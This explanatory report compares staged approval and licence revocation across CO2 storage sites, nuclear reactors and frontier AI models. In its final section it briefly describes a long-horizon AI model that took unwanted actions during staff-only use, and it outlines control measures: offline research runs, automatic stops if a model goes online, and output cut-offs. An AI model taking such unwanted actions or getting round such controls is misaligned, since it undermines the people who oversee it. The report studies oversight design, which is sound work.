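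After the transfer, routine inspections stop, and the state may reduce monitoring to a level that would still detect a leak. If it finds one, it must monitor more closely. The state must recover its costs from the former operator if the operator was at fault, such as through negligence, deceit, deficient data or concealing information. Otherwise it cannot ask the operator for more money, and taxpayers pay whatever the operator's original contribution does not cover.

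Proving fault decades later would depend largely on the operator's own records. For this reason, Offshore Norge wanted more detailed rules on handing over data. In *Implementation of Directive 2009/31/EC on the Geological Storage of Carbon Dioxide* (2011), the European Commission already expected operators to hand over all relevant raw data, including rock samples. The state could then check the operator's interpretation, whereas outsiders could not check SKB's when it left readings out of its MiniCan report.

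The 20-year minimum does not apply if the authority closes a store by withdrawing its permit. In that case the transfer takes effect once the site is sealed and all the evidence indicates permanent containment. The financial security stays in force until then.

### How an authority judges conformity

The Commission's guidance on these tests is not binding. The European Commission (2024) updated it in July 2024 to reflect technical and market developments. The 2011 version suggested the following tests:

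| What the operator has to show | Suggested test |
|---|---|
| Conformity: pressure | Modelled values within 5 per cent of measured values |
| Conformity: geology | No significant change to the geological model for five years before transfer |
| Conformity: whole record | The final model reproduces the site's history within the measurements' margins of error |
| No detectable leakage | Ten years without a leak, starting again after any repair |
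| Stability | Measurements change slowly and ever less, and are within 5 to 10 per cent of their predicted final values |

The five- and ten-year periods can overlap, and both can begin before the store closes. Besides pressure, the operator may compare the position and movement of the plume, the chemistry of the water and rock, and any rise or fall of the ground. The European Commission wanted each authority to set a tolerance for every quantity when it issued the storage permit. DOE planned to set most of its limits for Yucca Mountain at a later stage.

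Less precise instruments have wider margins of error, so a poorly monitored site can pass the test of the whole record more easily than a well-monitored one. An authority could avoid this by also setting a minimum precision for instruments in the permit.

Offshore Norge asked the Commission to explain what would count as "sufficient evidence" of permanent containment, because critics might otherwise produce contrary evidence just as an operator was about to hand over its site. The request is fair, but an authority ought to see contrary evidence before it accepts the liability. The association also asked whether a certificate from a qualified third party could be adequate proof of conformity. A certifier could usefully check the modelling, but if the operator chooses and pays the certifier, the authority still needs to be able to check the certifier's work.

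### Does a recalibrated model count as a prediction?

When a CO2 storage site behaves significantly differently from what its model predicted, the operator has to recalibrate the model to fit the observations. The European Commission described this as incorporating more data and expected most changes to come early in the injection period. Recalibration is unavoidable because boreholes sample only a tiny part of the rock, and injection reveals much of the rest.

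However, a model fitted to 20 years of measurements has not predicted them, and with enough adjustable quantities, modellers can make even a wrong model match the past. The five-year rule only partly addresses this. A change counts as significant if it moves a geological property outside the range that experts had previously thought possible, so modellers can keep adjusting within that range. They can also alter local details to match the edge of the plume. If the five years fall after injection has ended, very little may be happening, so even a crude model that predicted no change could pass.

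A stricter test would be to keep a dated copy of every version of the model and compare each one only with later measurements, so that a recalibrated model would be judged only on what happened after its last recalibration. The Commission similarly wanted operators to document how the site had performed relative to earlier predictions.

Sleipner, in the Norwegian North Sea, shows how such a comparison can work. Since 1996 the operator has injected up to about a million tonnes of CO2 a year into a sandstone roughly a kilometre below the sea. Seismic surveys, which use sound waves to image the rock, showed by 1999 that the CO2 had reached the top of the sandstone and spread into nine layers beneath thin bands of mudstone. The CO2 in the top layer then moved north along a ridge in the caprock faster than standard models predicted. By 2008 the plume was about three kilometres long.

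Modellers could improve the match by making the sand more permeable from south to north, by assuming that the CO2 was warmer and therefore lighter, or by mixing in a little methane. A good match therefore did not show which explanation was right, and different explanations can imply different speeds in future.

In 2015 Andy Chadwick and David Noy, of the British Geological Survey, reconstructed what modellers could have predicted with the information available in 1996, 2001 and 2006. They compared each set of predictions with surveys up to 2008, using measures such as the plume's area and how far it had travelled. The 1996 predictions generally included what happened, but the range was too wide to be much practical use. The 2001 range was much narrower, and the 2006 range narrower still. Chadwick and Noy proposed this convergence as the test of conformity. It is a better test than a close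 final fit because it measures whether forecasts improve, but it covers only processes that have begun.

The mismatch at Sleipner was harmless because the CO2 stayed in the sandstone, so the operator did not have to act. If the top layer of CO2 had been heading for a leaky old well, surveys every two or three years would probably have given enough warning to reduce injection.

### Two sites where the operator had to act

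At Snøhvit, under the Barents Sea, injection began in 2008 into the Tubåen Formation, a deep sandstone that the operator expected to take the gas field's CO2 for decades. Within three years, after only about 1.1 million tonnes had been injected, the pressure rose from about 290 bar to nearly 380. Engineers estimated that the rock would fracture at about 390 bar. OGCI explains that barriers divided the sandstone into compartments, so the CO2 could reach much less pore space than planned. The operator opened the well at a shallower level to send the CO2 into the Stø Formation above, and later drilled a second injection well.

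The operator caught this mismatch in time. Its instruments measured the pressure directly, and it had another rock layer available. The case also shows a weakness in a 5 per cent tolerance. A model that predicted no rise at all would have stayed within 5 per cent until the pressure passed 305 bar. By then the pressure had already risen about 15 of the 100 bar between the starting pressure and the fracture pressure. A tolerance based on the change in pressure would have exposed the error much sooner.

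In 2004, three companies began injecting CO2 at In Salah, in the Algerian desert, into a sandstone layer about 1.9 kilometres deep and only about 20 metres thick. Satellite radar showed the ground above the injection wells rising by about 5 millimetres a year. Rising pressure would normally produce a single bulge, but there were two parallel bulges above one well. This suggested that the injected CO2 had opened a long, steep fracture zone, and a seismic survey in 2009 supported this explanation. The companies lowered the injection pressure in June 2010 and suspended injection a year later, after storing about 3.8 million tonnes.

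The companies acted in time to prevent any known leak through the caprock, which is more than 900 metres thick, but probably too late to protect its lowest part, where the fractures are thought to extend 100 metres or more upwards. Satellites had recorded the uplift for years before the companies stopped injecting. The delay was partly due to the need to interpret a few millimetres of surface movement using a model of the rock beneath. Nobody had agreed in advance how much uplift, or what shape of uplift, would require the companies to stop.

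### Does a 20-year wait teach anyone anything?

At all three sites the surprises came during injection. This supports the objection Nepveu made in *Transfer of responsibility of CO2 storage sites*, a report for CATO, a Dutch research programme on carbon storage. Nepveu concluded that waiting, for example, 20 years after closure adds basically nothing. The operator must already have made a convincing safety case to get a permit, and monitoring during injection should have strengthened it. Injection is also the hardest test the rock will face, since conditions move towards equilibrium once injection stops.

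Specialists seem to give elapsed time little weight too. DNV asked stakeholders from several countries to rank eight considerations for closing a store. Evidence of a stable plume came first, conformity with models fourth and the passage of enough time last, OGCI reports. Oil companies commissioned the work and would benefit from earlier transfers, but the ranking agrees with Nepveu's physical argument.

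The argument is most convincing for a closed structure, such as an empty gas field, that confines the CO2. It is weaker for a sloping formation where the plume keeps moving. If a plume travels 50 metres a year, it takes 20 years to reach an old well a kilometre away, and that well will not have been exposed to CO2 during injection. Twenty years without a leak is also weak statistical evidence about the following thousands of years, so the value of waiting depends on whether a specific event is likely in that time.

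Official inspections also become less frequent during the wait. The European Union requires routine inspections once a year until three years after closure and every five years after that. An operator that waits 20 years might therefore be inspected about six times, although it must continue its own monitoring throughout.

### Liability as an incentive

Delaying the handover of liability can discourage an operator from doing careless work and leaving before the consequences appear, even if nobody learns anything during the delay. Suppose an operator could spend €5 million sealing old wells more thoroughly. This would reduce the chance of a €100 million leak after closure from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, an expected saving of €8 million. If the state took over liability at closure, the operator would receive none of that saving and would have no financial reason to do the work.

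A 20-year wait helps, but it may not be enough. If the risk is spread evenly over a century, the operator saves €1.6 million. If half the risk comes in the first 20 years, which is more plausible because the pressure is falling, the operator saves €4 million. Both savings are less than the €5 million cost.

The payment at transfer can make up the difference. In the second case, the risk remaining after 20 years is valued at €5 million without the extra sealing and €1 million with it. If the state charges the operator that amount, better sealing saves the operator another €4 million, for a total of €8 million, which makes the work worthwhile. A payment that covers only monitoring costs would not have this effect unless safer sites were also cheaper to monitor. Basing the contribution on each site's leakage risk, as recommended, could therefore do more to prevent careless work than a few extra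 years of waiting. Recovering costs from negligent operators also helps, if the state can prove negligence.

If liability is too heavy, companies may decide not to build stores at all. Weber (2017) noted that critics had called the Directive an obstacle to carbon storage. Operators are also uncertain about when they can leave. CCS Norway's *Regulatory Lessons Learned from Longship*, an account of Norway's first industrial capture and storage project, explains that the monitoring requirements and the time at which CO2 counts as safely stored can change during a project. Norway therefore agreed to share the cost of any leak from Northern Lights, the project's store, with its operator. That made the investment easier to justify but weakened the operator's financial reason to prevent leaks.

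### Longer and shorter waits elsewhere

Countries have chosen quite different periods, according to OGCI:

| Jurisdiction | Usual minimum after injection | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 20 years, or less if the authority is convinced | The state takes over |
| United States, federal rule | 50 years, or less if the site no longer endangers drinking water | The operator can close the site |
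| Alberta, Canada | 10 years | The province can take over |
| Australia, offshore | 15 years | The government can take over |

The American monitoring period is the longest, but its end does not by itself transfer liability to the government. EPA's rule is meant to protect underground drinking water, and it requires the operator to monitor pressure, the CO2 plume and groundwater quality.

Some states also let operators transfer liability to the state. North Dakota can take over a store ten years after injection ends. Its law allows the plume to still be moving if the CO2 is unlikely to cross the reservoir boundary. Wyoming counts a plume as stable only if it has essentially stopped expanding, but three consecutive years of monitoring can be enough to show this. A plume expanding by 5 metres a year would move only 15 metres in that time, which a seismic survey could easily miss.

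Many states also make operators pay into a common fund for long-term costs, usually at a fixed rate per tonne. OGCI found that the basis for many of these rates is unclear. A flat rate is simple to collect and provides money for repairs, but it doesn't reward operators for making repairs less likely, since careful and careless operators pay the same amount per tonne.

### No transfers so far

No transfer under Article 18 is on record, and none could be due yet under the 20-year default. In November 2025 the head of the industry group CCS Europe told Energy Intelligence that no fully commercial store was yet operating on EU territory. The European Commission's *Progress towards reaching the Union-wide target for CO2 injection capacity* (2026) describes a pilot at Ravenna, in Italy, that has injected about 25,000 tonnes a year since 2024. The Commission expected the first larger EU stores,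 Porthos in the Netherlands and Greensand in Denmark, to open in 2026. Northern Lights in Norway and a store in Iceland began commercial injection in 2025. Both countries apply the Directive but are not EU members.

Europe has a few older research storage sites, such as Ketzin in Germany, which has closed. But the Directive exempts research projects planned to hold less than 100,000 tonnes. Sleipner and Snøhvit are much larger, but neither has closed.

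A store that opened in 2026 and injected for 30 years would reach the default transfer date in 2076. The European Commission said in 2011 that it might change the 20-year minimum if evidence showed that sites usually took much more or less time to meet the criteria. As of 2026, no commercial store has closed and begun to provide that evidence.

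## How often regulators shut down licensed nuclear facilities

Power reactors have a much longer regulatory record than commercial CO2 stores. The NRC and its predecessor have licensed reactors in the United States since 1957, and in that time an operating reactor could come to a stop in several ways:

1. A temporary order stops a reactor until its owner fixes a stated problem.
2. A refusal to allow restart keeps a reactor shut after it has stopped for some other reason.
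3. A refusal to renew ends operation when the licence runs out.
4. Revocation withdraws the licence itself.
5. An owner under pressure may close the reactor before the regulator decides anything.

### What the American record contains

| Action | US power reactors | Gap in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary order | At least 12 reactors, in 1979, 1983 and 1987 | Official tables omit some orders |
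| Restart withheld | Some of the 52 outages of a year or more up to 2016 | How many of the 52 needed the NRC's consent to end |
| Renewal refused | None on safety grounds, against about 100 first renewals and 25 second ones | Owners who withdrew or never applied |
| Licence revoked | None known for safety reasons | Owners who closed first |
| Closure under pressure | No official count | The NRC lists closures by year, without reasons |

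The number of temporary shutdown orders is hard to establish. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1987), a report by the auditors of Congress, counted five operating plants ordered shut in 25 years. The four sites shut in 1979 and Peach Bottom in 1987 would make five. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes* describes five more reactors, which the NRC ordered shut within 30 days in 1983 over cracked cooling pipes. GAO also tabulated 16 enforcement orders for the fiscal years 1981 to 1986, with none in 1983. The 1983 shutdown orders are probably missing because the table did not include orders from the NRC's licensing office, which issued 500 to 600 between January 1981 and April 1987. Nearly all of those concerned plant design, and someone would have to read them to find out how many stopped a reactor.

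The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019) adds two California plants, Humboldt Bay and San Onofre, to those the NRC shut over earthquake protection. Lochbaum (2016), in *You Might be Operating an Unsafe Reactor If…*, found no further shutdown orders after Peach Bottom. David Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a persistent critic of the NRC.

The NRC has used its power over restarts more often, usually through a confirmatory action letter, which records what an owner has agreed to do. After workers found severe corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, such a letter required the owner to get the agency's approval before restarting (NRC 2002). Lochbaum counted 52 outages of a year or longer, and the NRC often issued a letter or a restart checklist during them. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) found that the NRC's restart decisions were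 reasonable but that the agency needed criteria for making them.

Renewal has become routine, and the NRC renewed 13 reactor licences in 2025 alone. By the zero-failure arithmetic used for canisters, about 125 renewals without a refusal are compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 2.4 per cent, low enough for an owner to ignore when planning. But owners decide whether to apply, so the count excludes plants that closed before they could be refused. Yankee Rowe, in Massachusetts, was one of two plants chosen to pioneer the renewal process, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety*. Doubts arose about whether its reactor vessel had become brittle, and the owner shut it in 1991 and never restarted it, so a probable refusal was never recorded.

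The NRC has taken back part of a licence renewal once. In February 2022 the commissioners decided that the environmental review behind the first renewals to 80 years did not cover the last 20 of those years. They left the licences of Turkey Point and Peach Bottom in force but shortened their terms from 80 years to 60. The agency restored Turkey Point's longer term in 2024, after a new review. Both plants kept running, because the removed years would not begin until the 2030s.

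### Two orders that took effect

In March 1979 the owner of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania told the NRC that two computer programs gave very different earthquake stresses for the same pipes. Engineers calculate several peak loads on a pipe separately and then combine them. The peaks occur at different moments, so loads with opposite signs do not necessarily cancel, but the older program added them as if they did. Loads of +10 and −8 came out as 2, whereas the accepted method, the square root of the sum of the squares, gives 12.8. Devanney, an independent writer, puts the calculated earthquake loads at a third to a sixth of the correct values.

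The engineering firm Stone & Webster had used the same program for four other reactors. On 13 March, five days after the meeting with Beaver Valley's owner, the NRC ordered all five reactors to shut down: Beaver Valley 1, Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia, FitzPatrick in New York and Maine Yankee. Harold Denton, who ran the licensing office, told reporters that an earthquake was unlikely to break a major pipe and leave the core without cooling. But the plants did not meet a specific regulation, and he considered that enough reason to shut them. In a letter to a businessman in Maine, Denton (1979) explained that one earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the systems meant to control it. The NRC expected the more than 200 reruns to keep the plants shut until between late April and early June at best. All five eventually restarted.

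On 24 March 1987 the NRC heard that operators at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered Unit 3 to shut within 36 hours, according to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. The NRC stated that it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, and it did not have to show that any equipment had failed. It also blamed managers for failing to find and correct the problem, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). One unit stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December. The outage cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

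In both cases the NRC acted within about a week, based on facts that nobody seriously disputed. Davis-Besse was a harder case because the evidence was inside a running reactor.

### Davis-Besse: the order nobody issued

In 2001 workers at Oconee, in South Carolina, found cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could shoot out and leave a hole in the cooling system. The NRC asked the owners of 12 vulnerable reactors to inspect by 31 December or explain why waiting was safe. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refuelling outage at the end of March 2002.

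GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes what followed. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles. With no other information, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (6 + 1)/(6 + 2), or about 88 per cent, that the seventh leaked too. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that leaks were likely, and the licence allowed no leakage from this part of the plant. In September NRC staff concluded that waiting would fail four of the agency's five safety principles, and they later doubted that it would meet the fifth. In November they sent the commissioners a draft shutdown order.

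When FirstEnergy was told of the draft order, it offered to shut the reactor down by 16 February, run it about 4°C cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". The NRC later learned that the operator would also have other duties. The agency accepted the offer and dropped the order.

The risk estimate behind this decision multiplied two numbers. The NRC put the chance of a nozzle failure causing a serious leak at 0.02 a year, and the chance of such a leak damaging the core at 0.0027:

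*0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 a year, or about 5 in a million over seven weeks*

Under the agency's guidance for temporarily relaxing a licence requirement, a risk above 0.5 in a million was unacceptable. The estimated risk was ten times that limit, and GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion.

In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the reactor's 15 cm steel lid. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick still kept the water in. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. The reactor stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million in work and replacement power.

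The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had accepted a later shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early one. The NRC's chairman rejected this on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003). He replied that the relevant experts had unanimously found no significant safety concern, that the cracks were within the range they had predicted, and that the NRC would have issued the shutdown order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. GAO found no records that could settle the matter, because the NRC had not documented its deliberations.

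Meserve was right about the cracks, and the delay did limited harm. The acid had probably been corroding the metal for years, so a December shutdown would have revealed the same hole seven weeks earlier. The standard of evidence is more troubling. According to GAO, officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to shut the plant for breaking its licence, and they could get that proof only if the plant shut. Meserve answered that the draft order rested on a different legal basis, which did not require absolute proof. If so, the agency could have ordered the shutdown but chose to negotiate, even though its risk estimate was above its own limit.

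### Canada: Parliament restarts a reactor

The NRU reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, run by the state company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), produced about half of the world's supply of a medical isotope used in heart and bone scans. During a routine shutdown in November 2007, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission found that AECL had not connected two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply built to survive earthquakes, although the licence depended on that upgrade. AECL kept the reactor shut. The commission never issued a formal shutdown order, but it would not agree to a restart until AECL had done the work or made a proper case for running without it.

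Hospitals began to postpone tests. In mid-December Parliament passed an emergency law that let the reactor run for 120 days despite the licence condition, and the reactor restarted within days. In January 2008 the government dismissed Linda Keen as the commission's president, hours before she was due to testify to a parliamentary committee. A federal court later upheld the dismissal because she served as president at the government's pleasure.

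A parliament may reasonably decide that a certain harm to patients outweighs a small chance of an accident, and this law was public and had an end date. The dismissal is much harder to defend, since it showed later presidents of the regulator that they could lose their jobs for saying no. The override also didn't secure the supply for long. In May 2009 NRU's vessel leaked because of corrosion, and the reactor was out of action for 15 months. Canada had relied on one old reactor, and the regulator took the blame for the lack of a backup.

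### Refusals and orders in Japan, France and South Korea

In November 2024 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart, its first such refusal under the rules adopted after Fukushima. Japan does not allow important reactor buildings above a fault that may move. The authority could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor, and the owner, Japan Atomic Power, had to prove otherwise. The authority had interrupted its review because the company rewrote descriptions of rock samples in its application.

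Japan's regulator and the NRC faced similar uncertainty about a hidden defect but reached opposite decisions, partly because the burden of proof lay on different sides. The consequences of refusal also differed. Tsuruga 2 had not generated electricity since 2011, so nobody lost power when the Japanese regulator refused. The company kept its original licence and said it would try again.

French cases are better evidence that a regulator can stop plants the country is using. In October 2016, with winter approaching and electricity already scarce, ASN gave EDF three months to shut five reactors and check steel parts that might contain too much carbon. In September 2017 it ordered EDF to shut the four reactors at Tricastin because an earthquake might breach a canal embankment and flood the site. EDF thought it could strengthen the embankment while the plant was running, but ASN disagreed. It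 allowed the reactors to restart about two months later, once the work was done.

South Korea's regulator shut down two reactors in May 2013 and kept two others from starting after it discovered forged test certificates for safety cables. All four had to stay shut until the operator replaced the cables. As with the American pipe calculations, inspectors could establish the fault from documents alone.

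### Why are orders so rare?

There are four common explanations, and each would leave different traces:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Reactors are mostly safe | Inspections after a shutdown seldom find anything serious |
| Threats and negotiated repairs do the work | Owners act soon after a draft order or warning |
| Owners close first | Owners stop without any warning from the regulator |
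| Lost output and politics deter regulators | Similar faults lead to weaker action where power is scarce or the owner is influential |

The first explanation is partly true. NRC inspectors found 12,170 violations in fiscal years 1981 to 1986, and the agency put fewer than 500 in its more serious classes. But long safety outages have not been exceptional. *On The UCS Report* (2006), from the industry blog NEI Nuclear Notes, puts American experience at about 3,100 reactor-years by 2006, which suggests about 4,100 by 2016. Lochbaum's 52 outages therefore amount to roughly one for every 80 reactor-years. When he asked the NRC whether several of these plants had been safe just before they shut, it replied that they had, because their several layers of protection made up for the faults, although the owners had to correct the faults before restarting. That position is coherent, but it makes it very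 hard to test the claim that the NRC would shut an unsafe reactor.

There is good evidence that the threat of an order leads owners to act. An NRC official told GAO in 1987 that owners had shut plants after receiving an order to show why they should not, before any shutdown order was issued. The draft order for Davis-Besse brought the inspection forward by about six weeks. Owners have also shut plants without formal threats. GAO examined five plants with long records of safety problems, including Davis-Besse in an earlier episode, and the NRC had sent none of them a show-cause order. In four cases the owner shut the plant after either a serious incident or its own finding that conditions were unsafe. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) describes the later owner-led shutdowns of Salem, Millstone and Cooper. These cases support the third explanation, but they also reflect poorly on the regulator,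 since some plants ran for years with known faults before anyone stopped them.

Deterrence is the hardest to measure. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the NRC let Diablo Canyon in California keep running with unresolved earthquake questions, although it had shut other plants over such questions. This is consistent with reluctance to close a large plant, but the cases are decades apart and the faults were not identical. The NRU case is direct evidence of political pressure, though the French orders show that such pressure does not always prevent a shutdown.

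Shutdown orders are probably rare mostly because threats and owners' own decisions make them unnecessary. Pressure on regulators probably matters mainly in close cases, when the evidence is incomplete and the plant is valuable. A regulator could test this by keeping every draft order, recording why it dropped each one, and comparing those reasons with what inspectors later found. The missing records at Davis-Besse would have provided this kind of evidence.

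### The American reforms since 2025

The executive order of May 2025 that set a one-year limit for renewal decisions also gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the limits by capping the fees the agency may recover, so a review that overruns costs the agency money. The order also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due by November 2026, and to cut its independent advisory committee on reactor safeguards to the legal minimum. After Davis-Besse, that committee had urged the agency to find ways to assess owners' safety culture.

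Deadlines have already changed practice. In April 2026 the NRC completed its fastest licence renewal ever, for Robinson 2 in South Carolina, and called this proof that it could work quickly without compromising safety (NRC, 2026). It also renewed the licences of the two St. Lucie reactors in Florida before it had finished consulting on endangered species, on the condition that the owner do whatever the consultation requires. A deadline for approval does not prevent a later shutdown order, but a reviewer who wants another six months of data now has to justify the delay.

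The NRC's independence has weakened more clearly. A February 2025 order extended White House review to the rules of independent agencies, including the NRC. In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner and former chairman, who said he was given no cause. Commissioners had previously been understood to serve fixed terms and to be removable only for reasons such as neglect of duty, a protection Keen did not have when the Canadian government dismissed her.

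The NRC also lost 357 staff and hired only 72 in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to its own figures. Changes to reactor oversight would reduce direct inspection by 38 per cent a year, according to Nuclear News' *Power & Operations* (2026). GAO recorded a fall of more than a third in inspection hours between 1995 and 2001, when the lid at Davis-Besse was corroding. More hours alone might not have prevented the damage, since inspectors saw the boric acid deposits and did not understand what they meant. Still, an agency with fewer experienced people is less likely to recognise such a sign and order a shutdown.

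### What makes the power to revoke credible

If a licence specifies in advance when a reactor must shut down, the regulator doesn't have to argue for a shutdown during a crisis. American reactor licences already contain many such triggers. If a required emergency generator fails, for example, the owner has a set number of days to repair it. If the owner misses that deadline, the reactor must shut down within hours, without an order from the NRC. Such triggers work only if they are based on the right measurement and the regulator keeps to them. The Davis-Besse licence allowed leakage of up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, but the leak that corroded through the reactor's lid was probably about 0.025 gallons a minute. In 2016 NRC staff were considering deadline extensions of up to four years for some repairs they judged to be low-risk.

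The NRC has resisted writing general criteria for shutdowns because triggers cannot cover everything. GAO recommended such criteria in 1987 and again in 2004. The NRC did not adopt the first recommendation and disputed the second, and one of its directors had argued that no "cookbook" could replace judgement about an individual plant. GAO agreed that the final decision must be made plant by plant, but wanted owners to know what kinds of problem could lead to a shutdown. GAO's position is better, because owners have less reason to stay away from a limit if they cannot tell where it is.

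A regulator can also shut a facility down only if the people who rely on it can do without it. At the rate FirstEnergy later paid, seven weeks of replacement power would have cost it about $23 million, which a large utility could afford. Patients who needed NRU's isotopes had no replacement supply. Safety regulation therefore depends on spare capacity, which the regulator does not control, and a government that licenses the only source of something essential has largely given up the power to revoke that licence.

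Fixed terms and removal only for cause protect the officials who make safety decisions. They also make it harder to remove an official who is just being obstructive, so published reasons and a right of appeal are needed as a check. A legislature that wants to override a safety decision can do so openly and for a limited time, as Canada's did, and doesn't need to dismiss anyone.

The burden of proof matters most when a defect is hidden. If the regulator must prove that a plant is dangerous, the owner gains by not looking for defects. Requiring the owner to show that the plant is safe gives it a reason to inspect early, which FirstEnergy did not do at Davis-Besse. This requirement will shut some sound plants, so it suits cases where an inspection can settle the question within weeks, as it could have there. When nobody can resolve the doubt, as with the fault beneath Tsuruga 2, the requirement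 amounts to permanent closure, and the regulator should be willing to say so.

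## Staged approval of AI systems: existing rules and proposals

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires developers to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier AI model (one of the most capable models of its time). Most existing approval stages are set by companies' own rules, so a developer usually decides for itself whether it may proceed.

### Stages inside the companies

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and release to customers, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research the model runs without an internet connection. If monitors detect that it has gone online anyway, the job stops automatically, and a separate system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表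 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The staff-only stage resembles the trial operation that Sweden requires of SKB, and it has already proved useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A limited number of staff used it and saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

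OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds for these decisions. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold to customers until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring. The committee therefore uses its power, but it is part of the organisation it oversees, whereas the nuclear regulator STUK is separate from Posiva, the company it regulates.

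Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before letting it do research aimed at making future models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wants a law requiring a longer wait for models with significantly greater capabilities. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement.

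A fixed-length wait is weaker than a hold point because the developer does not have to demonstrate anything for it to end. STUK kept Posiva waiting until the evidence was ready, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait ends regardless of what its testers have found. Amodei's version would be closer to a real hold point because the agency could extend the wait, especially if the law specified what the developer had to demonstrate.

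### Safety cases and outside evaluators

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

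A safety case for an AI model would also go out of date quickly. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposed linking each claim in the case to indicators that the developer keeps measuring. For example, a claim that a model cannot carry out a certain cyberattack would depend on the model's latest test scores. If an indicator passes a set value, software flags every claim that depends on it, and people then revise the argument. This is close to performance confirmation and has the same weakness as the Yucca Mountain plan, because it can only test claims that somebody thought to write down.

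Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why someone outside the company should read such documents. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed more uncertainty. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true speedup exceeded two.

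METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version along with other internal data. It calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

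The difference between 1.97 and two matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

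METR's outside check caught a public statement that was technically defensible but misleading, and METR published its correction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't examine much of METR's evidence. METR had secured the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

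METR also could not order Anthropic to do anything. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between METR and banking regulators, arguing that regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf is right about enforcement, although publicity can still put pressure on a company. OpenAI began a similar arrangement in November with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and delays before publication.

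### What governments can require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to conditional approval. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the provider can argue otherwise. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, but they do not need permission to release them. If the European Commission has serious concerns after a model's release, it can request under Article 93 that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

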